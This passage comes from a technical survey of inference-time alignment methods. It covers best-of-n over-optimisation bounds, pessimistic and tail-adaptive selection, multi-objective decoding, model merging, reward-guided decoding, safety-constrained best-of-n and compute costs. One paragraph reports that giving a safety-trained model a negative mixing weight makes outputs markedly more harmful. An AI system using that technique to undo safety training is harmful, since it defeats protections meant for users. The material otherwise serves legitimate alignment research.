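That protection weakens as n grows. Suppose one response in 10,000 is worthless but gets the highest score from a reward model that is otherwise accurate. Best-of-10 returns such a response 0.1% of the time, best-of-1,000 about 10% of the time and best-of-10,000 about 63% of the time.

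### The case against best-of-n

Huang and colleagues turn this weakness into a general bound. They assume that true rewards and reward-model scores both lie between 0 and R_max, and they judge a method by its mean true reward. Once n is large enough relative to C, the shortfall of best-of-n from the ideal is at most a constant times

R_max · C · log(R_max/ε) / n + √n · ε

The first term shrinks as n grows because a larger set of candidates is more likely to contain a good response. The second term comes from over-optimisation. Since best-of-n makes each response at most n times as likely, the mean squared error on the responses it returns can be up to nε², which gives a typical error of up to √n · ε.

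The best choice of n balances the two terms and leaves a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot improve on this rate in the worst case, although the limit set by coverage is proportional to ε. At ε = 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, so the best-of-n shortfall is ten times the coverage limit, ignoring constants.

They attribute the gap to n having two jobs. Raising n finds better candidates, but it also makes selection more aggressive. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of samples from the strength of selection. It replaces the KL penalty in the usual objective with a χ² penalty, which grows faster when a method makes rare responses much more likely. The exact solution is

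π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max(0, (r(x, y) − c)/β)

where r is the reward model's score and c is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight on a response grows linearly with its score, whereas the tilted distribution's weight grows exponentially. To sample from this distribution, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw N responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the value of c that makes their average weight equal to 1.
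3. Go through a set of N responses in order, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, and return the first one accepted.
4. If none is accepted, return one further draw from the reference model.

In the faulty four-response example, β = 1.04 gives c = 0. The method returns AA a third of the time, BA a sixth of the time and BB half the time. Its mean true reward is 0.924, which is higher than best-of-n, guidance or mixing can reach at any setting, because BB is only 1.5 times as likely as AA.

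With the right β, this method reaches the coverage limit up to a constant factor. For any fixed β, drawing more samples cannot push its performance below a guaranteed level, though it can still decline to that level. The method needs roughly R_max/β samples, while sampling from the tilted distribution by the same accept-or-reject procedure can take exp(R_max/β). When R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 10 samples compared with 22,000.

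Huang and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that the tilted distribution can miss the coverage limit at every β. Sampling from it more accurately would therefore not solve the problem, because the distribution gives too much weight to high scores.

### Testing the pessimistic method

The experiments used questions with checkable answers from three benchmarks: GSM8K (school arithmetic), the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, and MATH (competition problems). The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference model, Phi-3-Mini, for each of four reward models. Best-of-n used 8,192 samples.

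| Benchmark and method | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | ARMO (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimistic | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| GSM8K, best-of-n | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| MMLU, pessimistic | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MMLU, best-of-n | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MATH, pessimistic | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |
| MATH, best-of-n | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |

The pessimistic method scored higher in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. The researchers also chose the best β for the pessimistic method while leaving n fixed at 8,192. The results show that pessimism protects against an excessive n, which matters most with a weak reward model such as OASST, but not that it beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

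Huang and colleagues offer an explanation for the small differences. When an answer is either right or wrong, the ideal method makes every correct answer more likely by the same factor, 1/p. The largest ratio between π° and π_ref then equals the average ratio, C. They prove that in this case well-tuned best-of-n reaches the coverage limit up to a logarithmic factor.

The two ratios can differ widely when quality varies by degree. For example, suppose the reference model gives a particular response one time in a million, and π° gives it 1% of the time but otherwise behaves like the reference model. The largest ratio is about 10,000, while C is only about 101. Huang and colleagues expect pessimism to have a clearer advantage in cases like this, such as grading whole proofs instead of final answers, but their main experiments don't include any. They ran only a preliminary study on open-ended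 instructions.

### The case for best-of-n

Sriraman and Block (Block is also an author of the paper by Huang and colleagues) reach a different verdict by changing how they measure success, reward error and coverage:

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Mean true reward | Win rate over the reference model |
| Reward-model error | Root-mean-square error in scores, ε | Share of response pairs put in the wrong order, ε_pw |
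| Coverage | Average ratio, C | Probability beyond M times the reference model's, E_M |

The reward error measure ε_pw depends only on the order of the scores, as best-of-n does. Doubling every score would leave ε_pw unchanged but could greatly increase ε.

E_M is the total probability cut off when each response's probability under π° is capped at M times its reference probability. In the four-response example, if π° always returns AA, then E_2 is 1/2 and E_4 is zero. E_M measures how much of the ideal method's behaviour cannot be reproduced by a method that makes each response at most M times as likely as it is under the reference model.

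Sriraman and Block prove that the shortfall of best-of-n in win rate is at most a constant times

n · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, where M = n / log(1/ε_pw)

They also prove that no other method that samples and scores responses can beat best-of-n by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is therefore close to optimal for win rate.

This does not contradict the theorem of Huang and colleagues. Their worst case involves a small set of rare responses that greatly change the mean reward but hardly affect the win rate. Which measure is better depends on whether the size of a reward matters or only the ranking it gives. If one answer in a thousand would save a company millions, for example, mean reward is the better measure.

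In both papers, best-of-n gets worse when n is too large. In the example where one response in 10,000 is overrated, the reward model misorders only about one pair in 5,000, but best-of-10,000 returns a worthless response most of the time.

Sriraman and Block's remedy is simpler than the χ² method. It draws N responses, keeps the top 1/M of them by score and returns one of those at random. M sets the strength of selection, and N affects only how accurately the method finds the cutoff. The shortfall in win rate is at most a constant times E_M + M · ε_pw + 1/N, so increasing N no longer increases the risk.

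This method still needs the right strength of selection. In the faulty four-response example with M = 2 and a large N, it returns AA and BB equally often, and its mean true reward is 1.040. With M = 4, it always returns BB, and its mean true reward is 0.693, the same as the reference model's.

Sriraman and Block also construct cases in which the χ² method's shortfall in win rate, even with the best β, exceeds their own method's by any chosen factor. They still expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice when an operator does not need performance to hold up at large n. Their argument rests on proofs and on the observation that best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better than the χ² method in the earlier experiments. A direct test on open-ended answers of varying quality would be more informative, because that is where the two theories disagree.

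### How often best-of-n over-optimises

The bounds describe worst cases. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, measured how often real reward models cause a decline. Their analysis uses a calibration curve, Q(u), which gives the mean true reward of responses at each position u in the reward model's ranking, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. For continuous scores, the mean true reward of best-of-n is

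V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

As n grows, best-of-n returns more of its responses from the top of the reward model's ranking. At n = 64, about half come from the top 1%. A reward model can therefore be accurate overall and still fail on the top-ranked responses, which best-of-n selects most often.

They prove that V(n) can decline only if Q declines somewhere. Whether it does depends on the kind of error in the scores. If the true reward is bounded and each score equals the true reward plus an independent random error, there are three typical outcomes:

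- With normally distributed errors, quality keeps improving with n.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink more slowly, quality levels off.
- With heavy-tailed errors, extreme scores reveal almost nothing about quality, so best-of-n eventually falls back to the reference model's average.

Reward errors can do more harm when they depend on the quality of the response. If scores are noisiest for bad responses, the highest scores go to bad responses, and best-of-n can do worse than choosing a response at random, even when the errors are normally distributed.

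The researchers tested this on public data with 32 responses per prompt, covering 13 reward models and five tasks with checkable answers. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses was no worse than average. The six exceptions were all on a set of Python programming problems. Eurus-RM-7B improved accuracy at n = 2, but by n = 32 accuracy had fallen 5.9 percentage points from that peak. Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and the much larger Nemotron-340B reduced accuracy at every n above 1, with losses of 16.5, 17.1 and 7.6 points respectively.

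A second experiment used 256 answers per mathematics problem and four reward models. None of the models produced a statistically clear decline in accuracy when given both the question and the answer. When given only the answer, one model, based on Tulu 3, did produce a clear decline on competition problems, where accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6.0 points. Replacing the question with a placeholder did not cause a clear decline, so the cause may be the change in chat format rather than the missing question.

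Serious over-optimisation therefore seems uncommon at the values of n used in practice, at least on these tasks. The result is less reassuring for larger n, since 32 responses cannot reveal a fault confined to the top 1% of scores. It also provides little evidence about open-ended answers, which cannot be checked automatically.

### Choosing how hard to optimise

If true quality rises and then falls along the ranking, V(n) has at most one peak, and an operator can look for it. Khalaf and colleagues' claim that there is a single turning point for any bounded true reward is too general. Suppose responses are good from the middle of the ranking to the 99th percentile, bad above that, and good again in the top 0.001%. Best-of-n would then return a good response 92% of the time at n = 5, 1% at n = 1,000 and almost always at n = 1,000,000.

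The HedgeTune algorithm finds the n at which mean true reward peaks, using a set of responses that have both proxy scores and true rewards. It converts the scores to positions in the ranking, then solves for the n at which a small increase no longer changes the mean true reward. It can also tune β in soft best-of-n. The calibration is done only once, but it requires true rewards, which might come from a stronger model that takes too much compute to run on every response.

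In a test on 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy disagree with the true reward only among the top 5% of scores. From about n = 50, the true reward was roughly 10% higher with tuned soft best-of-n than with plain best-of-n. In a more realistic test, they trained reward models with only 44 million parameters on preferences from a larger gold model. In the runs where over-optimisation occurred, tuning prevented the decline in gold reward. In runs where the proxy always disagreed with the gold model, the best setting was equivalent to sampling from the reference model.

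Gui, Shao and colleagues tested a simpler procedure, choosing a cap on n with half of the data and evaluating it on the other half. For the six problematic combinations, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32. A rank-based form of soft best-of-n did equally well. Errors at the top of the ranking predicted which caps would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy predicted this almost as well.

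The same idea can guide the choice of λ. For an exact mixture of whole responses, the mean true reward changes with λ at a rate equal to the covariance between the true reward and the log-ratio over responses sampled at the current λ. An operator could generate some responses at that λ, have people rate them and check whether a higher log-ratio still goes with a higher rating. If it does not, increasing λ further is unlikely to help. In the faulty four-response example, the covariance reaches zero at λ = 1.27, the peak found earlier. This test is only approximate for token-by-token mixing.

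Calibration gives one setting for many prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, instead choose between aggressive and pessimistic selection for each prompt, without true rewards:

1. Draw N responses and scale their scores to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Use the top √N scores to estimate how closely responses cluster near the maximum.
3. Set α between 1 and 2, with a higher value when more responses are close to the maximum.
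4. Select a response at random, weighting each one by (1 + (α − 1)r/β)^(1/(α − 1)).

As α approaches 1, the weight approaches exp(r/β), as in soft best-of-n. At α = 2, the weight is linear in the score, as in the pessimistic method. The reasoning is that aggressive selection is worth the risk when high scores are rare, but helps little when many responses already score near the top.

Hsu and colleagues tested this with up to 1,024 samples on the three benchmarks that Huang and colleagues used, and on open-ended instructions scored by a separate reward model. They report that the true reward from best-of-n eventually declined, that the χ² method stopped improving early, and that their own method reached a higher true reward than the χ² method and did not decline. They acknowledge that the estimate in step 2 can be unreliable with fewer than 50 samples, and many systems draw fewer than that.

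Scores alone may also not be enough to detect the risk. Gui, Shao and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores was worse than chance at predicting where a cap on n would help. However, they used a different statistic from Best-of-Tails and lacked the data to test that method directly.

Another option is to intervene less often. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* describes a method that intervenes only when the model is uncertain about the next token, inserting a few tokens chosen using the reward model's gradient. The paper reports greater robustness to reward hacking than sampling-based search. The gradient still comes from an imperfect reward model, so the benefit probably depends on how rarely the method uses it.

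Apart from the last method, these experiments all test selection among complete responses. None of them increases n, w and λ against the same imperfect reward, so they cannot show which of best-of-n, guided decoding and logit mixing would lose quality first in practice.

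## What changes when several objectives must be balanced?

So far, each method has optimised a single reward. Users often want several things from a response, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and they differ in how much weight they give each. Training a separate model for every set of weights, in steps of 0.1, would require 11 models for two objectives and 66 for three. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead train one model per objective and combine the models during decoding, using the user's chosen weights.

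### Why the models multiply

Suppose developers train a model π_i for each reward r_i, always from the same reference model and with the same β, and the training goes perfectly. Each model is then proportional to π_ref exp(r_i/β). Raising each one to the power w_i and multiplying gives

Π_i π_i(y|x)^(w_i) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(Σ_i w_i) · exp( Σ_i w_i r_i(x, y) / β )

If the weights sum to one, the reference model has an exponent of one in the product, and the product is the tilted distribution for the weighted reward Σ_i w_i r_i at the original β. DeRa is the special case in which the second model is the reference model, whose reward is zero for every response.

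If the models used different values of β, each reward would effectively have weight w_i/β_i. With β = 0.1 for the first model and 0.2 for the second, equal weights w_i would count the first reward twice as heavily as the second.

The four-response example illustrates this if the original reward measures helpfulness and we add a harmlessness reward of 0 for AA, ln 9 for AB, ln 8 for BA and ln 2 for BB. The table shows the two models at β = 1 and their combination with equal weights.

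| Response | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model | Exact product | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.444 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 0.211 |
| AB | 0.111 | 0.450 | 0.273 | 0.317 |
| BA | 0.222 | 0.400 | 0.364 | 0.315 |
| BB | 0.222 | 0.100 | 0.182 | 0.157 |

BA is the best compromise and the most likely response under the exact product, although it is not the most likely response under either model alone. Token-level mixing instead makes AB slightly more likely than BA. The helpfulness model gives A a probability of 5/9 as the first token, mostly from AA, and the harmlessness model gives it 1/2, mostly from AB. No response can have both endings, so A is a worse opening than these probabilities imply. Conflicting objectives can therefore add to the token-level error described earlier.

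### Multi-objective decoding

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), introduced by Shi and colleagues, looks for the single response with the highest product instead of sampling. It needs no normalising constant, because the constant does not affect which response ranks first. They prove that, among all responses whose weighted reward reaches a certain threshold, this is the one to which the reference model assigns the highest probability.

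Finding the best response exactly would still require searching all responses, so MOD adds the models' weighted logits and picks the top token at each step. It can also keep several partial responses. In the example, picking the top token returns AB, with a weighted reward of 1.10, while keeping two partial responses finds BA, with 1.39.

The method also works for models trained with penalties other than the usual KL divergence. If training used the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, the right combination is a weighted harmonic mean of the models' probabilities instead of a geometric one. The harmonic mean is lower when the models disagree. If two equally weighted models assign a response probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.071 and the harmonic mean is 0.020, before normalisation.

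This works only if the penalty's slope becomes infinite as a response's probability approaches zero. Every probability then stays positive, and the reward can be recovered from the ratio π_i/π_ref. The χ² penalty behind the pessimistic selection method in the previous section does not meet this condition. It gives a probability of exactly zero to every response that scores below a cutoff, so the trained model's probabilities do not show how far below the cutoff each one scored.

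Shi and colleagues illustrate the loss with an extreme case that has no penalty. Each of two models always returns the response that is best on its own reward, which scores 1 on that reward and −1 on the other. Of the two remaining responses, one scores 1/2 on both rewards and the other scores 0 on both. The response that scores 1/2 is the better compromise, but neither model ever produces it, so no way of combining the models can identify it.

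### How well MOD balances objectives

Experiments usually plot the average score on each objective for many sets of weights. The outer edge of these points is the Pareto frontier, where raising the score on one objective lowers the score on another. The main baseline is rewarded soups, which averages the models' parameters instead of their logits.

Shi and colleagues trained two Llama 2 7B models to summarise Reddit posts, one for quality and one for faithfulness. MOD generally gave better trade-offs between the two objectives than rewarded soups or models retrained for each set of weights. They also trained three assistants, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of rewarded soups, but retraining balanced harmlessness and humour better than MOD did.

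These comparisons were not made at equal KL divergence from the reference model. MOD does not sample from a distribution, so the researchers could not measure its divergence directly and instead used example responses to show that its text stayed close to the reference model. Some of MOD's advantage could therefore come from moving further from that model.

A third experiment combined models of different sizes: a 7B model trained on code and two 13B models trained on different preference data. The table shows benchmark scores, where higher is better except for toxicity.

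| Model or mixture | General reasoning | Arithmetic | Toxicity | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B code model | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
| 13B model, helpful and harmless dialogue | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| 13B model, general feedback | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Equal weights | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| Weights 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.6 | 45.1 |

The last mixture beat each individual model at reasoning and programming. With equal weights, however, it did worse at programming than all three models, so the results depend heavily on the choice of weights. The derivation does not strictly cover this experiment, because a 7B and a 13B model cannot share a reference model.

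Weights can also be negative as long as they sum to one. In a test with Alpaca-7B-based models, giving the helpfulness model a weight of 5 and the safety model a weight of −4 lowered the harmlessness score from −8.26 to −14.88, while helpfulness barely changed. Someone who controls the weights can therefore use a safety-trained model to make responses more harmful, not just reduce that model's effect. With the same weights, the rewarded soups method produced responses that repeated a single word.

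### Averaging weights instead of logits

MOD runs one network per objective for every token. Rewarded soups combines the networks before generation starts, using θ = Σ_i w_i θ_i, where θ_i are the parameters of model i. The result is one network of the usual size, so each token needs only one forward pass, however many objectives there are.

This saving depends on stronger assumptions. The models must share the same architecture and starting parameters, and a good model for each set of weights must lie somewhere between the specialised models in parameter space. Shi and colleagues prove that KL-regularised training does not guarantee the last condition.

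Whether averaging models' parameters works depends on how the models differ. If they differ only in a final linear layer, their logits are linear in the parameters that differ, so averaging parameters and averaging logits give identical results. But suppose one model is a copy of another with the signs reversed in two matrices of an attention layer. The layer uses only the product of these matrices, so the two models behave identically. Averaging their parameters with equal weights would set both matrices to zero and destroy the layer's function.

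Liu and colleagues found that averaging DeRa's two models performed worse than mixing their logits, even though the models differ only in alignment training and should be relatively easy to average. Shi and colleagues' results show the same pattern.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, identify another cause of the loss and a way to reduce it. Their illustration uses a model with two parameters, u and v, and these rewards:

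r₁ = −(u − 1)² − (v − 1)²
r₂ = −(u − 3)² − 4(v + 1)²

The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1), so averaging the two trained models gives (2, 0). The best point for equally weighted rewards is (2, −0.6), because the second reward falls four times as steeply as the first when v moves away from its preferred value. Combining the models' outputs has an advantage here because a full probability distribution reflects this steepness, while the locations of the two optima do not.

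To improve on ordinary model averaging, Bone Soup trains each model on a mixture of the rewards. In the example, one model uses 40% of r₁ and 60% of r₂, and the other uses the reverse. Averaging these models gives (2, −0.58), with a weighted reward of −2.601. The maximum is −2.6, and the ordinary average gives −3.5.

With more objectives, each model is trained with a weight above one half on its main reward, and the rest is divided equally among the other rewards. Short training runs help choose the main weight. The system then chooses mixing coefficients so that the combined reward matches the user's preferences. For a user who wants 50% of each of two rewards, it uses the two models equally. For 80% and 20%, the coefficients would be 2 and −1, so strong preferences can require extrapolation.

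Xie and colleagues score the merged models by their weighted reward for each set of preferences. They report better Pareto frontiers and closer control than earlier merging methods. Bone Soup still runs only one network per token.

### Guiding a frozen model with several preferences

Reward-guided decoding can also balance several objectives. GenARM, for example, can use a separate token-level reward model as the guide for each one:

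next-token probability ∝ π_base(v) · Π_i π_i(v)^(α_i/β)

Here π_i is the guide for objective i, and the α_i are preference weights that sum to one. With k objectives, this requires running k + 1 networks per token. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang et al., 2025) replaces the separate guides with one that takes the preference weights as an input. This guide is a frozen language model with a small set of added trainable parameters, some of which a linear layer computes from the preference weights. Each training step draws random preference weights and uses them to combine the losses for the objectives, so the guide learns the whole range of trade-offs.

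*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026, a different team from Bone Soup's) also uses a single guide. It computes one set of features for all objectives, then rescales and shifts them according to the preference weights. It is also trained on judgements of which response is better overall under a given set of weights.

Both studies used Alpaca-7B as the base model, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives and 11 sets of weights, and both report two measures. Hypervolume is the area of outcomes that at least one tested setting matches or beats on both objectives. The mean inner product is the sum of the objectives' scores, each multiplied by the user's weight for it, averaged over all the sets of weights. It is higher when a method scores well on the objectives the user weights more heavily.

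| Method | Networks per token | Hypervolume, Lin and colleagues | Inner product, Lin and colleagues | Hypervolume, Xie and colleagues | Inner product, Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 1 | 69.8 | 1.40 | 68.5 | 1.61 |
| MOD | 2 | 90.0 | 2.15 | 88.7 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | 3 | 99.3 | 0.80 | 97.7 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 2 | 113.4 | 2.59 | 109.0 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | 2 | not tested | not tested | 129.2 | 3.58 |

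One study limited responses to 1,024 tokens and the other to 512, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the methods rank in the same order by hypervolume in both. GenARM had a larger hypervolume than MOD but a lower inner product, so it reached good combinations without following the requested weights as closely. Its results clustered in parts of the frontier and left gaps. GenARM's inner product more than doubled between the studies, which suggests this measure is sensitive to the experimental set-up.

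UniARM's improvement over PARM came mostly from the guide's new design. Without the overall judgements, UniARM's hypervolume was 123.5. Those judgements were based on reward-model scores, and the final results were also measured with reward models, so part of the remaining gain may come from a closer fit to the evaluation method.

The same 7B guides could also steer a 65B Alpaca model. In Xie and colleagues' tests, UniARM's hypervolume advantage over PARM shrank from 18.5% to 9.1% with the larger model. They left out MOD and rewarded soups at that size because both would have required training two 65B models.

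With helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as objectives, the benefit of PARM's single guide varied widely. PARM's hypervolume was 85% larger than GenARM's when 1.1B guides steered Llama 2 7B Chat, but 22% larger when 7B guides steered Tulu 2 13B. In the second test, GenARM took 18.6 seconds to generate 128 tokens and PARM took 8.7, which is consistent with PARM running two networks instead of four.

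Merging can also supply both the base model and the guide. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, argue that one fixed base model cannot suit every user, because base models differ in how far a guide can steer them. Their method has two stages:

1. Use Bone Soup to build a base model for the user's preferences.
2. Merge the value models for the different objectives into one guide, and use it to adjust the base model's logits.

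The value models can be trained predictors of reward or log-ratios between tuned and untuned models. However many objectives are added, this design runs only one merged base model and one merged guide, whereas MOD would run every specialised model. The study reports that value models can be averaged successfully and that the full method has better frontiers and control than existing methods. Training takes longer, however, because developers need both the specialised base models and the value models.

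### Best-of-n and a limit on harm

Best-of-n needs only a small change to handle several objectives. It ranks responses by a weighted sum of their rewards, Σ_i w_i r_i. Generating each candidate requires running only one network, and the reward models score the complete responses afterwards. If the system keeps the candidates and their reward scores, a user can change the weights and rerank the candidates without generating more text.

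Best-of-n with one reward uses only the order of the scores, but with several rewards the gaps between scores also matter. Doubling all the scores for one objective gives it twice as much influence, so a weight of 0.5 on each reward does not guarantee an equal balance.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proposes choosing the weight from a safety requirement. Its method, LARA, uses a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm. An operator sets a limit on the average cost, and LARA finds the penalty η for the combined score r − ηc:

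1. Draw several responses from the reference model for each of a small set of prompts, and score them with both models.
2. For a trial value of η, weight each response by exp((r − ηc)/β), normalise the weights for each prompt and compute the average cost.
3. Raise η if the cost is above the limit and lower it if the cost is below, until the two match. If the cost is already within the limit at η = 0, no penalty is needed.
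4. Use r − ηc as the reward in best-of-n or a guided decoder.

This search works because the average cost under the tilted distribution never rises as η increases. In the four-response example, let the cost be the negative of the harmlessness reward. At β = 1 and η = 0, the average harmlessness is 0.86. If an operator requires an average of at least 1.31, the search settles at about η = 0.5, and average helpfulness falls from 0.92 to 0.74.

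The guarantee applies to the tilted distribution, which best-of-n only approximates. The limit is also on average cost, so a system could meet it while occasionally producing a very harmful response.

The LARA experiments used Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B. With best-of-n, penalties below the calibrated value broke the cost limit, and penalties above it reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. A further comparison on 1,024 prompts measured average helpfulness and harmlessness, but not hypervolume. For Llama, best-of-n with the calibrated penalty of 0.6 had the best balance of any inference-time method, according to separate reward and cost models. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a training method, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, which trains the model under the same kind of cost limit, did best overall.

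ARGS, PARGS and controlled decoding were all less helpful but more harmless than the original fine-tuned model in this comparison. This agrees with the earlier dialogue results in which best-of-n outperformed token-by-token guidance. The test did not include GenARM, PARM or UniARM, so it does not show whether best-of-n would beat these newer methods.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings provided weaker evidence for the calibration. Its ratings of best-of-n hardly changed whether the penalty was 0, 0.6 or 2. The researchers note that its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models, so it may not have judged the two qualities separately. That could explain the result, but it also means that no independent judge has confirmed the improved trade-off.

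### Adding a new objective

All of these methods let a user change the weights on existing objectives without training. They differ in how they handle an objective the developers did not plan for, such as shorter answers or a more formal tone.

| Method | What a new objective requires |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n and LARA | A way to score complete responses |
| MOD | A model trained for the objective, with the same vocabulary |
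| Rewarded soups | A model trained for the objective from the same starting parameters |
| GenARM | One new guide |
| PARM and UniARM | Retraining the shared guide |
| Bone Soup and Merge-and-Guide | Retraining all the base models, because each one's reward includes every objective |

Only best-of-n and LARA can accept a new objective without any training, provided a suitable scorer exists, such as a word count for length. ARGS can use a new reward model in the same way, but must use it to score unfinished text. MOD and rewarded soups need no further training if someone has already released a compatible model for the objective.

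UniARM represents each objective by encoding a written description, so an operator might eventually be able to add a new objective by describing it, without changing the guide's structure. However, the published experiments cover only objectives it was trained on.

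## What does each method cost, and what access does it need?

A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic per parameter for each token it reads or generates. A 7B reward model therefore adds, for each token it reads, about a tenth of the compute a 70B model uses to generate one. The table applies this rule to a 70B model, with plain decoding set at 1.0, and counts two bytes per parameter for the weights. All the figures are calculated, not measured.

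| Method | Computation per token of the final answer | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding, or a single retrained or averaged model | 1.0 | 140 GB |
| Guidance by a 7B token-level reward model | 1.1 | 154 GB |
| Adding the logit shift of a 7B tuned and untuned pair | 1.2 | 168 GB |
| Mixing two 70B models | 2.0 | 280 GB |
| ARGS with ten candidate tokens and a 7B reward model | 2.0 | 154 GB |
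| Best-of-16 with a 7B reward model | 17.6 | 154 GB |
| Ten 20-token look-aheads per token, with a 7B reward model | about 220 | 154 GB |

Best-of-16 generates and scores 16 tokens for each token the user sees, so its total compute is 16 × 1.1 = 17.6. Block-wise search with 16 candidates per block takes the same compute. The look-ahead method, a shortened form of Transfer-Q, generates and scores 200 tokens for each token it keeps.

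These figures assume that every model keeps a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to process them again. Without a cache, the reward model in ARGS would have to reprocess the whole answer so far for each of ten candidates at every step. For a 500-token answer, the ARGS figure would rise from 2 to about 250.

The cache also takes up memory, which the table leaves out. A model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B stores about 0.33 MB per token. Sixteen answers of 1,000 tokens need about 5 GB, much less than the weights, but sixteen reasoning traces of 32,000 tokens need about 168 GB, more than the weights.

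### Why elapsed time differs from computation

To produce one token, a GPU has to read all of the model's weights from memory. This usually takes longer than the arithmetic if the GPU is generating only one response, so the GPU can generate several at once with little added delay. When Geuter and colleagues quadrupled the candidates for each step of a solution from four to 16, the time per step rose by 65% for a 7B model on one type of GPU and by 119% for a 14B model on an older type.

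Look-ahead methods benefit in the same way. Transfer-Q took about 18 times as long as GenARM in the test described earlier, although the table implies that it needs 200 times as much computation.

Mixing cannot spread its work out like this, because both models need the chosen token before either can start on the next one. If they take turns on the same hardware, their times add up. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) reports 24.9 milliseconds per token for a 13B model under one prompt, about 49 when its logits were mixed under two prompts, and 97 under four. On separate hardware, the models can run at the same time, so each token takes as long as the slower model plus the time to exchange logits. A pair of small models, one tuned and one untuned, would then add little delay to a 70B model.

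A user may still prefer logit mixing even if it takes longer in total, because it can show each token as soon as it is chosen. Best-of-n can't show any of its answer until every candidate is complete and the reward model has scored them all.

On a busy server, other users' requests already fill the GPU's spare capacity, so generating sixteen candidates for one request displaces fifteen other responses. Computation is then a better guide to cost than the time one user waits.

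### Training costs and repeated use

Each method also depends on some earlier training. An operator might be able to download the trained models, but otherwise has to pay for them.

Retraining the 70B model is the main alternative. If developers use DPO on 60,000 pairs of 500-token answers, they train on 60 million tokens. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model on existing text, and DPO also runs the reference model on every answer. The total is about the same as the computation needed to generate 240 million tokens with the 70B model. The last column below divides that total by each method's extra computation per token to show how many 500-token answers an operator could generate before retraining would have taken less computation. These figures are also calculated rather than measured.

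| Method | Trained models it needs | Answers before retraining is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 7B token-level reward model | The 7B guide | 4.8 million |
| 7B tuned and untuned pair | The tuned 7B model | 2.4 million |
| Mixing two 70B models | An aligned 70B model | 480,000 |
| Best-of-16 | A 7B reward model | 29,000 |
| Ten 20-token look-aheads | An aligned 70B model and a 7B reward model | 2,200 |

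The alternative to mixing or look-ahead is a second training run with a new regularisation strength or a new reward. The table excludes the compute used to train the 7B models, which is about a tenth of that for a 70B model per token. Its figures also hold only if the first run succeeds and the retrained model is as good as the method it replaces, and neither is certain.

Reinforcement learning can take far more compute than DPO. According to Zhu and colleagues, training DeepScaleR, a 1.5B reasoning model, took 3,800 GPU-hours, and repeating DeepSeek-R1's training with a model of that size would take at least 70,000. Retraining would then save compute over a decoding-time method only after many more answers than with DPO.

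Mixing saves the most compute in the search for the right strength. Testing six values of λ on 1,000 prompts, with 500-token answers, takes as much compute as generating 6 million tokens by plain decoding. Six DPO runs of the size above would take 240 times as much.

### Drafting tokens for a mixture

Speculative decoding reduces the time a large model takes to generate text. A faster model drafts several tokens, and the large model then scores them all in one pass. A rule for accepting or replacing each token ensures the output has exactly the same distribution as the large model's own.

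The same rule works when the target is a mixture. In the four-response example at λ = 2, token-level mixing picks A as the first token with probability 0.61. Suppose the reference model writes the draft, starting with A or B with equal probability. The decoder always keeps a drafted A, because A is more likely under the mixture than under the reference model. It keeps a drafted B with probability 0.39/0.50 = 0.78 and otherwise replaces it with A. The final probability of A is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.22 = 0.61, which matches the mixture.

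Dekoninck and colleagues apply the rule to sums of any number of logit terms:

1. Draft several tokens using only some of the terms.
2. Evaluate a postponed term for all the drafted tokens in one pass.
3. Go through the tokens in order, accepting or replacing each one so that it follows the distribution with the new term included.
4. After a replacement, discard the rest of the draft.
5. Repeat for the other terms until every token has passed through the whole sum.

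The test used Llama-2-13b, and each term was the same model with a different prompt, such as one asking for a formal or happy style. A simple table of likely next words also supplied drafts.

| Terms in the sum | Ordinary time per token | Speculative time per token | Model calls per token, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
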